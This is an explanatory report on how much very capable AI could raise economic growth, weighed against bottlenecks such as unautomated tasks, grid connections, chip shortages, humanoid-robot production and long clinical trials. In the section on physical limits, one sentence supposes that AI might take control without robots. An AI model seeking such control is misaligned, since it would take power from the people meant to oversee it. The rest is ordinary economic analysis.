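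Another part of the explanation is that most economists expected rapid AI to have little effect on growth by 2030. They did differ about AI's progress. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of at least 20 per cent, and another quarter gave it 6.7 per cent or less. But the median economist expected rapid AI to add only about one percentage point to growth by 2030, so moving from 6.7 to 20 per cent changes the overall forecast by little more than a tenth of a point. For someone who thinks rapid AI would bring 30 per cent growth, the same move would change the forecast by almost four points, and the date of arrival would matter enormously. Cunningham may therefore be right about why AI executives and economists disagree, even if he is wrong about the disagreement among economists.

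Economists' forecasts of labour-force participation in 2050 differ partly because they disagree about what rapid AI progress would do to it. That disagreement accounts for 39.7 per cent of the spread, while disagreement about how likely rapid progress is accounts for 0.2 per cent. The gap between the two shares is widest for this outcome, where the stakes for workers are highest.

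## Bottlenecks between what AI can do and what the economy produces

Economists who expect very capable AI to raise growth only a little are usually thinking of bottlenecks, which are steps that AI has not sped up and that therefore limit the whole process's output. For example, software may draft a contract in seconds, but the client still takes a week to read it. How much such steps hold back an economy depends on how much of the work they make up and whether people can find a way around them.

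### The arithmetic of unautomated work

Suppose a team needs ten hours to produce a market report, five for research and five for interviews and checking. If AI makes the research instantaneous and nothing else changes, the team needs five hours per report and can write twice as many. In general, if AI makes a share *s* of a process instantaneous, and nobody can speed up or skip the rest, output rises at most

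1 / (1 − *s*)

times. The maximum is twofold at 50 per cent, tenfold at 90 and a hundredfold at 99. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only part of a program.

If AI only speeds up a share *s* of the work by a factor *k*, the gain is 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*). Doing half the work ten times as fast raises output 1.8-fold, close to the limit of two. After that, improving the AI matters much less than extending it to the other half of the work. Small disagreements about the last tasks also lead to large disagreements about output. Output can rise at most tenfold if AI takes over 90 per cent of a process, but a hundredfold if it takes over 99 per cent. Amodei's claim that a worker becomes ten times as productive when AI does 90 per cent of the job is the same calculation.

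The formula assumes that people need every task in fixed proportions. Often they can use more of what has become cheap and less of what has stayed expensive. A patient who can't get an appointment may settle for a chatbot's advice, though no amount of advice replaces an operation. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the relative use of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If σ is below 1 and workers can move to the remaining tasks, the maximum gain becomes

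(1 / (1 − *s*))^(1/(1 − σ))

where *s* is the share of costs that the automated tasks made up at the start.

| Share of work AI makes free and instantaneous | No substitution (σ = 0) | Some substitution (σ = 0.5) | Easy substitution (σ = 1 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 4-fold | no limit |
| 90% | 10-fold | 100-fold | no limit |
| 99% | 100-fold | 10,000-fold | no limit |

When σ is below 1, economists call the tasks complements. As one of them gets cheaper, people use more of it but spend a smaller share of their money on it. Computers seem to fit this pattern. They have become vastly cheaper and spread to almost every workplace, yet information technology is still only a few per cent of American output. Software alone is about 2 per cent, so under the simple formula even free and unlimited software would make America only about 2 per cent richer.

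### What would limit a very intelligent system

Amodei accepts much of this reasoning. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagined millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He then asked what such a system could not speed up. He proposed studying the "marginal returns to intelligence" for each task, adapting the economic concept of the marginal return to labour or capital, which is the extra output from one more unit when everything else stays the same. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots.

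He named five limiting factors. The first is the speed of the outside world, because cells take days to grow and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data can also be scarce. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead. People add constraints through laws, habits and institutions, including the rules for clinical trials. Finally, physical laws set absolute limits, such as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

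Amodei expects all of these except physical law to loosen with time. For example, researchers might find laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, or design trials that need fewer patients. He thinks having many more talented researchers could make major biological discoveries at least ten times as frequent. One of his examples is the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system it comes from since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

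CRISPR shows that a lack of insight held back at least one discovery, but people remember it because it worked and forget the ideas that looked equally promising and failed in the laboratory. Amodei's stronger argument is that many discoveries don't depend on one another. An eight-year trial delays each drug by eight years, but companies can test a hundred drugs at once if they have enough money, doctors and volunteers. A slow step therefore postpones the benefits of AI without necessarily reducing them, so it is a weaker constraint than a step with limited capacity.

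### From saved minutes to national productivity

Several economists have tried to estimate AI's effect on growth from studies of individual workers. Acemoglu's calculation, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), is the one that others revise. It estimates the gain in total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labour and capital combined, over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, set out its four inputs:

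1. Tasks that AI could do or help with make up 19.9 per cent of the economy.
2. Using AI will pay in 23 per cent of those tasks, a figure from a study of computer vision. Multiplying the two gives 4.6 per cent of the economy.
3. AI saves 27 per cent of labour costs in those tasks, the average of a 40 per cent gain in a writing experiment and 14 per cent in a customer service centre.
4. Labour accounts for 57 per cent of the cost of the tasks, so the saving on total cost is 27 × 0.57, or 15.4 per cent.

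The result is 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0070, a gain of 0.7 per cent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. In May 2024, Acemoglu lowered the last input from 0.57 to 0.535, which reduces the gain to 0.66 per cent. His forecast for output is higher, at 0.9 to 1.6 per cent, because it includes the equipment firms buy in response to AI.

The multiplication rests on Hulten's theorem, which holds that a small improvement in one part of an economy raises total productivity by the size of the improvement times that part's share. Even if AI did 4.6 per cent of all work instantly and at no cost, the bottleneck formula would allow a gain of only 4.8 per cent over the decade, so anyone who expects much more has to dispute the 4.6 per cent figure.

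Aghion and Bunel do dispute it. They keep Acemoglu's method and his 57 per cent, but change the other three inputs. For exposure they use 60 per cent, from a study of the abilities a job requires rather than its tasks. They raise the share of tasks where AI pays from 23 to 50 per cent, because the lower figure assumed AI would never get cheaper, while the cost of computing has recently fallen by about 22 per cent a year. Their figure for savings is 40 per cent because they include an experiment in which programmers gained 56 per cent. Acemoglu had left it out because its task was so narrowly defined. Multiplying the four inputs gives 6.8 per cent over ten years, or 0.68 points a year.

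That is nearly ten times Acemoglu's estimate, which the three changes multiply by about 3, 2.2 and 1.5. The factor of 3 is the least secure, because Aghion and Bunel found no figure for the share of GDP behind the 60 per cent and assumed it would be similar to the share of tasks. Their second change is easier to defend, since a price that stays fixed for ten years is implausible for AI. Their estimates range from 0.07 points a year, when they combine the lowest published inputs, to 1.24, when they combine the highest.

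Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also account for links between industries. In *Miracle or Myth?*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) estimate that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth. Their total combines three effects. AI raises productivity directly in the industries that use it, and other industries gain by buying cheaper inputs from them. The third effect, an idea that goes back to the economist William Baumol, reduces the total. If AI makes accounting cheap but leaves nursing unchanged, nursing takes up a growing share of spending, and the economy's average growth moves towards that of nursing. Growth is then limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve", a phrase the OECD economists take from an earlier paper on AI and growth.

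In a follow-up paper, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) assume a 30 per cent gain per task, close to Acemoglu's 27 per cent. Unlike Acemoglu, they don't multiply the gain by labour's share of costs, because a worker who finishes sooner also frees a desk and a computer. This choice alone raises the result by about three-quarters. Instead of using Acemoglu's 23 per cent, they project how many firms will use AI in their core business by 2034. The slow case assumes AI spreads as electricity did, the middle case as computers and the internet did, and the fast case as mobile phones did.

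| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Filippucci and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 10–30% in farming, mining and construction; 50–80% in knowledge-intensive services |
| Part of it where firms use AI within ten years | 23% | 50% | 30% to about 60% in the United States |
| Gain per task | 27% of labour cost | 40% of labour cost | 30% of total cost |
| Labour's share of cost | 57% | 57% | not applied |
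| Added growth per year | 0.07 points (TFP) | 0.68 points (TFP) | 0.4–1.3 points (labour productivity, US and UK) |

The last column is not quite comparable with the others, because labour productivity also rises when workers get more equipment. Newer estimates have tended to be higher. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) models 65 American industries and estimates a gain of up to 0.9 points of TFP a year. Anthropic applied the same kind of formula to its own usage data and got 0.7 to 1.8 points, according to the blog post *AI Economics* (2026).

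A gain of one point a year would be large by historical standards. Computers and the internet added about 1 to 1.5 points to American labour productivity growth during the 1990s boom, according to the OECD economists. But the gain would be temporary, Aghion and Bunel point out, because this source of growth runs out once every firm has adopted AI and reorganised around it. Most of these estimates also take the gain per task from experiments with early AI assistants, and both Acemoglu and the OECD economists based exposure on what models of about 2023 could do, alone or with added software. Today's systems can do far more, so the figures for gain per task and exposure are probably too low.

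### The case for explosive growth

These calculations cover AI that helps produce today's goods and services but leave out AI that makes discoveries, an omission Acemoglu's critics have objected to. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* calls discovery the most important channel and argues that even a modest shift in research from people towards computing could double productivity growth.

Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed the theoretical models in which growth accelerates. In these models, the supply of workers usually limits growth. If a country doubles its machines but not its workers, and capital earns about 40 per cent of income, a standard model predicts that output rises by only 32 per cent (2 to the power 0.4 is 1.32), because each machine has fewer people to work with it. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, doubling the machines doubles output. The economy can then invest part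 of that output in more machines, and growth no longer slows for lack of workers.

Research adds a second loop. New ideas have always depended on the number of researchers, which grows slowly. If AI can do research, a richer economy can build more artificial researchers, whose ideas make the economy richer still. Karger and colleagues' summary is that the growth rate then keeps rising, provided that AI automates both production and research. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives an illustrative path of 2 per cent growth in the first year, 8 per cent in the fifth and 25 per cent in the tenth. Such acceleration also requires the number of artificial researchers to grow faster than good ideas become harder to find.

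Some economists who take the argument for explosive growth seriously are still unsure of it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) considered regulation, physical limits and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They gave explosive growth roughly even odds by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour.

The gap between the two camps is wider than some accounts suggest. Per year, the 18 per cent growth in one of Korinek's scenarios is about 250 times Acemoglu's figure from the first version of his paper, which was 0.71 per cent over ten years. AI Frontiers describes the difference as 25-fold because it compares Korinek's figure for a single year with Acemoglu's for the whole decade.

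### The reply from weak links

Charles Jones of Stanford University has written models of explosive growth, but he now makes the most developed argument that it will come late, if at all. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. He notes that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. In his view, growth will speed up only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Harm may come sooner, because an attacker needs to break only one link.

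Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) models production as a set of tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1. Using American data since 1950, it estimates that around half of past growth came from handing tasks to machines, according to a summary of their Princeton talk published by Markus' Academy under the same title (2026).

A firm replaces a worker when the machine becomes equally cheap, so it saves nothing at first. It gains later, because machines improve faster than people do. In the paper's March 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti put that difference at 3 percentage points a year or more in every sector they studied. An earlier abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), gave at least 5 points on a slightly different measure. If the cost of a newly automated task falls by 3 per cent a year, it takes about 23 years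 to halve, so even a wave of automation raises output slowly.

The model projects that output will be about 4 per cent higher by 2040, and that a growth explosion may become visible only some time after 2100. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites these figures as typical of what puzzles AI researchers about economists. But if all machines improve as quickly as computer chips have, growth in the model reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even this is too slow, and predicts at least 30 per cent by then because automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

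The historical analysis assumes that machines become competitive with workers gradually, as those that replaced farmhands and welders did, but a new AI model can cost a small fraction of a worker's wage on the first day it can do the task. The large immediate saving to firms would bring some of the gains forward. There would still be tasks that AI can't do, however, and the weak-links argument depends on those tasks.

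### Where the two sides part

Both sides would largely agree about the extreme cases. People no longer limit growth if machines can do every task, including research, repairs and building more machines. But if one essential task still needs people, and nobody can improve it or find a substitute, growth eventually slows to the pace of that task. The two sides disagree about whether AI and robots will take over nearly all essential tasks within a few decades, and how easily an economy can do without the rest.

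The bottleneck formula shows roughly what "nearly all" means. Growth of 30 per cent a year for ten years would multiply output almost 14 times. With no substitution and no other source of growth, AI would have to make about 93 per cent of all work instantaneous, including physical work. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the share would be 73 per cent. For ten years of growth at 10 per cent, the bottom of Amodei's range, the shares would be 61 and 38 per cent. In Acemoglu's calculation, AI affects 4.6 per cent of the economy within a decade, and in Aghion and Bunel's it affects 30 per cent.

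Amodei's forecast doesn't require AI to do every task, but unless substitution is fairly easy, AI must reach well beyond office work. The results depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which nobody has measured for tasks that AI has not yet taken over. The case for explosive growth is internally consistent but weak on timing, because a few tasks that are hard to automate, or a shortage of power, chips or robots, could delay that growth by decades even if AI itself works as expected.

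### What firms have gained so far

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because AI writes code well and programmers' work leaves detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent. They found no corresponding increase in downloads.

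The bottleneck formula can reproduce this gap. If programmers write code 2.8 times as fast and releases rise by 30 per cent, coding must make up about 36 per cent of the work behind a release. Even instantaneous coding would then raise releases by no more than 56 per cent. This is only an illustration, because the 2.8 comes from the top of the range, a 180 per cent increase in activity, and more activity can mean longer programs. The figure for downloads suggests a separate limit, which is that people have only so much use for new software.

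Part of the remaining work is checking what AI produces. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of having AI do a task falls with the cost of computing, while the cost of checking the result still depends on human time. The paper suggests that chat, images and short pieces of code spread first because a person can judge them in seconds. Fewer people may be able to check work in the future, because junior staff learn to judge it by doing the routine tasks that firms now give to AI. The paper's model is theoretical and doesn't show how large the constraint is in practice. It probably matters less in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof.

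Surveys show that firms are adopting AI faster than they are seeing results from it. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 per cent of companies with revenue above a billion dollars said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Profit is an imperfect measure, however. If competitors all use AI to cut costs, they may have to pass the savings on to customers, who gain even though no firm's profit rises.

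The US Census Bureau surveys a much broader range of businesses. Its figures published in August 2026 show that the share using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, based on the same question. AI Frontiers had written in May that adoption was below 10 per cent in most sectors. A few sectors with much higher adoption could explain the difference, or AI Frontiers may have used figures from an older, narrower question. Neither figure measures how much a firm uses AI. A shop that writes its advertisements with a chatbot and a bank that has automated its loan department may both count as users.

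The history of electricity also suggests that returns would be low at this stage. Early electrified factories kept the layout of mills, with machines lined up along a single rotating shaft. According to Aghion and Bunel, productivity rose only from the 1910s, about thirty years after the invention, when small motors let each machine stand wherever the work required. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) describes a related idea, the "productivity J-curve", in which firms first spend heavily on training and reorganisation that the statistics don't record as investment, so measured gains arrive late. Flat profits in 2026 could mean that the gains are delayed in this way or simply that they are small. If profits stay flat for several more years, it will be easier to tell which explanation is right.

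### Could AI clear its own path?

Unlike electricity, AI might help to redesign the factories that use it. AI Frontiers notes that electrification took about 40 years and computerisation 20, and suggests that AI could shorten its own adoption by automating compliance work and speeding up regulatory approvals. AI agents could also connect old company systems, one of the obstacles that Wan and colleagues found in their simulations. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a critic argues that nobody can confidently rule out ways to speed up or get around most of the bottlenecks on Amodei's list.

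That is a good reason not to treat today's obstacles as permanent, but it does not show that they will disappear quickly. Some exist because people disagree or want protection. An AI system can prepare an application to a medical regulator overnight, but the regulator still decides how much evidence to demand, and a hospital wants to know who pays if the software misses a tumour. Catalini and colleagues also warn that when AI is used to check AI, systems with the same blind spots will approve one another's mistakes and give their users false confidence.

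Several statistics would show whether AI is removing the bottlenecks that limit its economic effect. In software, releases and downloads would start to catch up with coding activity. AI Frontiers recommends watching adoption surveys to see whether use accelerates in health care and other regulated, labour-intensive sectors, where friction should be greatest. If copywriters' pay falls but nurses' and teachers' pay does not, AI is still confined to the easier tasks. If pay gaps narrow across many occupations faster than retraining could explain, that would suggest AI is moving on to the harder ones.

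Research figures would be the most informative test of the explosive scenario. If it is right, patents per dollar of research spending should rise, projects should take less time to reach a patent filing, and more clinical trials should succeed. Most importantly, scientific output should begin to rise with computing power instead of with the number of scientists. In May 2026 AI Frontiers found no rise in American patents per researcher and no shortening of drug approval times. Patents and approvals come well after the laboratory work, so these figures are still weak evidence about the most recent AI systems.

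## Electricity, chips, robots and other physical limits

Some of the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues argued that even very capable AI would be held back by the years it takes to build power plants, data centres and robot factories. How long such limits last depends on their cause. Physical laws are permanent, but a shortage of power lines or chip factories ends once enough are built. If the obstacle is a permit or a price, a regulator or an investor can sometimes remove it within months.

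Physical law is the least important limit on the four predictions. Computer chips still use thousands of times the minimum energy that physics requires, so engineers have plenty of room to improve them. Physical law limits the climate prediction most clearly. Separating a tonne of carbon dioxide from ordinary air takes at least 120 kilowatt-hours, however well the machine is designed. Removing the roughly 40 billion tonnes that people emit each year would therefore take at least 4,800 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours), about a sixth of the electricity the world now uses. Today's machines need several times that minimum.

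Construction times would most slow progress on ending poverty and solving climate change, because both require power stations, roads and equipment in almost every country. The time needed to build robots also protects manual workers' jobs while robots are scarce. Permits and prices mainly delay data centres, which slows the spread of AI. Physical limits protect office jobs least, because software running in existing data centres could do the work. AI might also take control without robots.

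### Electricity and the grid

Data centres are the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI models. They used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world total, after five years of growth at 12 per cent a year. Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver* attributes this estimate to the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts use at 485 TWh in 2025 and projects about 950 TWh for 2030, around 3 per cent of the world total. The agency's newest outlook, published on 19 November 2026, projects 1,000 TWh for 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Both projections imply growth of about 15 per cent a year, slightly slower than the 17 per cent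 in 2025.

The world as a whole can generate enough electricity for data centres. In the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, renewable output alone grows by about 1,000 TWh a year, roughly ten times the yearly increase in data centres' demand. The agency's director, Fatih Birol, expects countries to add 12,000 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity in the next ten years, compared with 5,000 GW in the last ten, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026). Electric cars and air conditioners will use much of the added electricity.

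The difficulty is getting enough power to particular places soon enough. According to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, 140 proposed data centres in Britain could together need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand. Planned sites in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would also need far more power than the local grids can support. The IEA does not expect developers to build them all.

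Worldwide, more than 2,500 GW of projects, including solar farms, batteries and data centres, are waiting for a grid connection. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that grid operators could connect up to 1,600 GW of these in the near term by using existing lines better and changing the rules, for example by letting a customer connect sooner if it agrees to use less power when the grid is full. If that is right, rule changes and equipment upgrades could clear up to two-thirds of the queue before new lines are finished, while the rest needs new construction. Infobae reports that annual spending on grids, now about $400 billion, would have to rise by about half to meet demand in 2030.

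Some American developers are trying to avoid the queue by building gas power plants next to their data centres. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, counted 47 GW of such projects. According to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, by August the IEA knew of about 180 GW of planned American gas plants linked to data centres, though that total may include plants feeding the public grid. In April the IEA found that developers had begun clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the onsite projects, and it expected only 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

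Gas turbines are scarce after orders rose by 70 per cent in 2025. The load of an AI data centre can also swing by more than half its capacity within a second, so a developer who wants reliable power has to build 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the site needs. Small nuclear reactors will take longer than turbines. Data-centre companies have signed conditional deals for 45 GW of them, but the first are not due until around 2030.

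### Chips and money

The supply of chips also limits how much computing data centres can add, even where they have enough electricity. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor to supply data fast enough to keep it busy. This memory became scarce around the end of 2025, and in April 2026 the IEA expected the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Manufacturers are also short of capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one unit. New chip factories take years to build and equip, so at first higher prices do little to increase supply and mostly affect which customers get the chips.

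The November outlook predicts that shortages of memory, packaging and power equipment will persist "in the coming years", and the IEA says it has lowered its forecast for electricity use because of them. Kauf plots the delays for these parts, and for turbines, transformers and new transmission lines, on a scale from two to six years. Delays of that length matter more to predictions that AI will transform the economy by 2030 than to forecasts that run to 2050.

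IEA (2026) estimates that a leading AI data centre, including its computers, costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt of capacity, five to ten times as much as a nuclear power station. The agency tracks 93 purpose-built AI sites, which had reached about 17 GW by September 2026 and should have about 50 GW when complete. At those prices, the remaining 33 GW would cost $1.3 trillion to $1.7 trillion.

Companies invested $565 billion in data centres of all kinds in 2025, and the IEA expects another $4 trillion by 2030. Technology companies cannot pay for all of this from their own funds, so they have to borrow or sell shares, and the pace of building depends on what investors expect to earn. If investors lost confidence, construction could stop faster than it would from any shortage of turbines. Some investors have already become more cautious. By late November 2026, a fund that holds smaller companies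 renting out AI computers had lost more than 43 per cent of its value that year, according to Asianet Newsable, although a broader data-centre fund had gained over 9 per cent.

### What robots do now

Factories worldwide installed just over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59 per cent of them in China, and about 5 million were in use, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association. Most of these robots are programmable arms that weld, paint, lift or assemble. They can repeat a movement precisely for years, as long as people have arranged the workplace so that every part arrives in the position set in the program.

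The International Federation of Robotics, a trade association, forecasts that factory robot installations will grow about 7 per cent a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. It has little reason to underestimate its own market, so robot makers apparently don't expect explosive growth before 2030.

Outside factories, companies bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which carries the IFR's figures, reports that nearly half of them move goods, mostly in warehouses and deliveries, while others guide visitors or clean floors. In homes, the dependable robots are still vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers, which work on mostly flat surfaces and do no harm if they miss a patch.

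Musk's forecasts rely on humanoid robots because they could in principle use the tools, stairs and kitchens that people already have. In its first count, the IFR found that makers sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 centimetres) in 2025, excluding consumer and military models. Many of these do no productive work, the IFR's secretary general says in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Research institutes bought some, and companies use others to collect data for training AI. Carmakers, among the first customers, are testing single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers per plant.

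The IFR also says that most humanoids at work do one specialised job and often need teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot from a distance. Teleoperation can move a job to a country with lower wages, but a person still has to do it. So well under 7,000 humanoids replace a worker without a remote operator, though nobody seems to have counted them.

### Why hands are harder than mathematics

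AI systems now solve research-level mathematics problems, but no robot on sale can reliably tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make a computer play draughts like an adult than to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He attributed this to evolution, which had refined movement over hundreds of millions of years but had had very little time to refine abstract reasoning. People find movement easy only because they don't notice how much their brains do to control it.

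A more practical explanation for why robots lag behind language models is a shortage of training data. Language models learned from trillions of words that people had already written, but there was no comparable archive of manual work. When more than 20 institutions pooled their recordings in 2023, the resulting dataset, Open X-Embodiment, had about a million examples of robots carrying out a task. This shortage is why companies buy humanoid robots just to record what they do.

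Robots also practice more slowly than software does. A model can attempt a mathematics problem thousands of times in an hour while software checks the answers. A robot learning to fold a shirt needs about a minute for each attempt, and someone has to unfold the shirt before the next one. Engineers can speed this up in simulation, which has worked well for walking and balance, but simulators reproduce cloth, friction and soft objects badly. The humanoids at China's robot games in August 2026 ran and boxed, which rely on the skills that robots learn best in simulation.

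The final obstacle is reliability. If a household chore has 20 steps and a robot succeeds at each one 95 per cent of the time, it finishes the whole chore without a mistake only 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, this rises to 82 per cent. A robot's mistakes, such as dropping a plate, can also be harder to undo than a chatbot's bad paragraph, which the user can delete. Robots that detect and correct their own mistakes would do better than these figures suggest, and researchers are working on that.

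None of these obstacles is permanent. More robots would produce more data, which would make the next robots more useful and easier to sell. Sceptics who took AI's early failures in mathematics as a sign of lasting weakness were soon proved wrong, and those who doubt robots could be too. But even with a perfect program for controlling humanoids, companies would still have to build enough machines to supply every workshop.

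### How long would a billion humanoids take?

Suppose makers build 7,000 humanoids in 2025 and then double their output every year. After *n* more years, the total they have built is

7,000 × (2^(*n* + 1) − 1)

The total reaches about 918 million by the end of 2041 (*n* = 16) and passes one billion early in 2042. The table shows how much the answer depends on the doubling time.

| Output doubles every | Growth per year | Total passes one billion in |
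|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 300% | 2034 |
| 1 year | 100% | 2042 |
| 2 years | 41% | 2056 |
| 3 years | 26% | 2070 |
| 6.6 years | 11%, the growth in industrial robot installations in 2025 | 2117 |

The starting figure matters much less. Bank of America expects makers to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030, according to The Straits Times. The 2026 figure is almost 13 times the IFR's count for the year before, which suggests that the bank may be using a broader definition. Shipments would then double roughly every 13 months. If output reached 90,000 in 2026 and then doubled every year, the total would pass one billion in 2039, only three years earlier than if it started from the IFR's count.

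Few products have doubled as quickly for as long as solar panels. The amount installed each year grew from about 0.3 GW in 2000 to about 600 GW in 2024, doubling about every 2.2 years. At that pace, the billionth humanoid robot would appear in about 2059. For it to appear by the early 2040s, humanoids would have to spread about twice as fast as solar panels, even though they are far more complicated.

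The calculation leaves out everything that could interrupt the doubling. Factories would have to make more than 900 million humanoids in 2042 alone, roughly ten times the number of cars and lorries the world makes in a year now. They would need motors, gears and sensors on the same scale. Musk has said that nearly all the parts of Tesla's Optimus robot are new and have no supply chain yet, according to Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*, a Bulgarian news report. If each robot drew 300 watts on average, a billion of them would use about 2,600 TWh a year, more than five times what data centres used in 2025.

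Wear has little effect on the number of working robots while output is doubling every year. If each robot lasted five years, about 97 per cent of all those ever built would still be working, because most would be nearly new. If output grew by only 11 per cent a year, the share would be about 41 per cent. The calculation also assumes that a billion customers want a humanoid at the price offered, which depends on whether the robots can work without supervision.

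The estimate could be too pessimistic because it leaves out the possibility of robots building more robots, along with the factories and parts needed to make them. The doubling time could then fall, as in the models of explosive growth. The robots would still need mines, refineries and power stations, and the process could not start until humanoids did ordinary factory work without help.

### Experiments that take years

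Better designs don't always shorten the tests that follow. In January 2020 the American company Moderna designed its covid vaccine about two days after seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and regulators authorised it that December. In the main trial, about 30,000 volunteers received two injections four weeks apart, and researchers then had to wait until enough of them had caught the disease to compare the vaccine with a placebo. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved about two days out of eleven months.

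More volunteers could have shortened the wait, because a larger group reaches the required number of infections sooner. Adding volunteers doesn't help when the treatment lasts for years. In the ATLAS trial, nearly 13,000 women who had already taken the breast-cancer drug tamoxifen for about five years either stopped or continued for another five. The longer treatment reduced deaths from breast cancer, but almost all of the reduction came after the extra five years had ended, so no analysis of the early results could have measured it.

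Doctors often use an earlier sign instead, such as a shrinking tumour, and AI may help find better ones. But researchers first have to follow patients long enough to show that the sign predicts survival. For a new kind of drug, that evidence may not exist yet.

Testing materials can be just as slow. Steel in a power station gradually stretches under heat and load, a process called creep, and designers need to know what stress it can bear for 100,000 hours, or more than eleven years. They usually test it for at least a third of that time, nearly four years, and extrapolate the rest. A hotter furnace speeds up the test but may damage the metal in ways that normal use would not, so the result can be misleading. AI can reduce the number of alloys worth testing, which saves a great deal of money and avoids many failed tests, but the final candidate still needs years of testing.

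These waiting times delay new medicines and new energy equipment far more than they delay the use of existing ones. Vaccines, fertiliser and solar panels passed their tests long ago, and poor countries could use much more of all three without more testing. Slow trials are therefore a stronger reason to doubt predictions of quick cures than predictions of progress against poverty or emissions.

### How far the limits could ease

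Companies have been building faster than many people expected. *Beyond the AI Hype*, by the European think tank CFG, projected that four large technology firms would spend more than $250 billion in 2025, mostly on AI infrastructure. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* puts that year's capital spending by five firms at more than $400 billion and projects a further 75 per cent rise in 2026. The extra firm explains some of the difference but probably not most of it. The 93 AI sites that the IEA tracks also grew tenfold in two years.

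Electricity use, however, has grown about as fast as the IEA projected. The agency says shortages have made its more aggressive scenarios for the next few years less likely, despite the increased spending. Part of the extra money has presumably gone to higher prices and to projects that will open later. The agency sees a greater chance that electricity use will exceed its projections after 2030, because today's investment in chip factories and power equipment should have eased the shortages by then.

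Rising efficiency is a better reason to doubt that electricity will hold AI back. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. If simple AI queries replaced every ordinary internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres consume. But people keep giving AI more demanding work. Making a video or having an agent carry out a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

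If efficiency improved tenfold each year, three years of gains would cancel out a thousandfold increase in energy per task. Even if efficiency only tripled each year, a kilowatt-hour would do 243 times as much of the same work after five years. A limit on electricity is therefore a much looser limit on what AI can do, as long as these gains continue. But they don't reduce the energy a robot's motors need to lift a box, or increase the number of electrical transformers a factory can produce.

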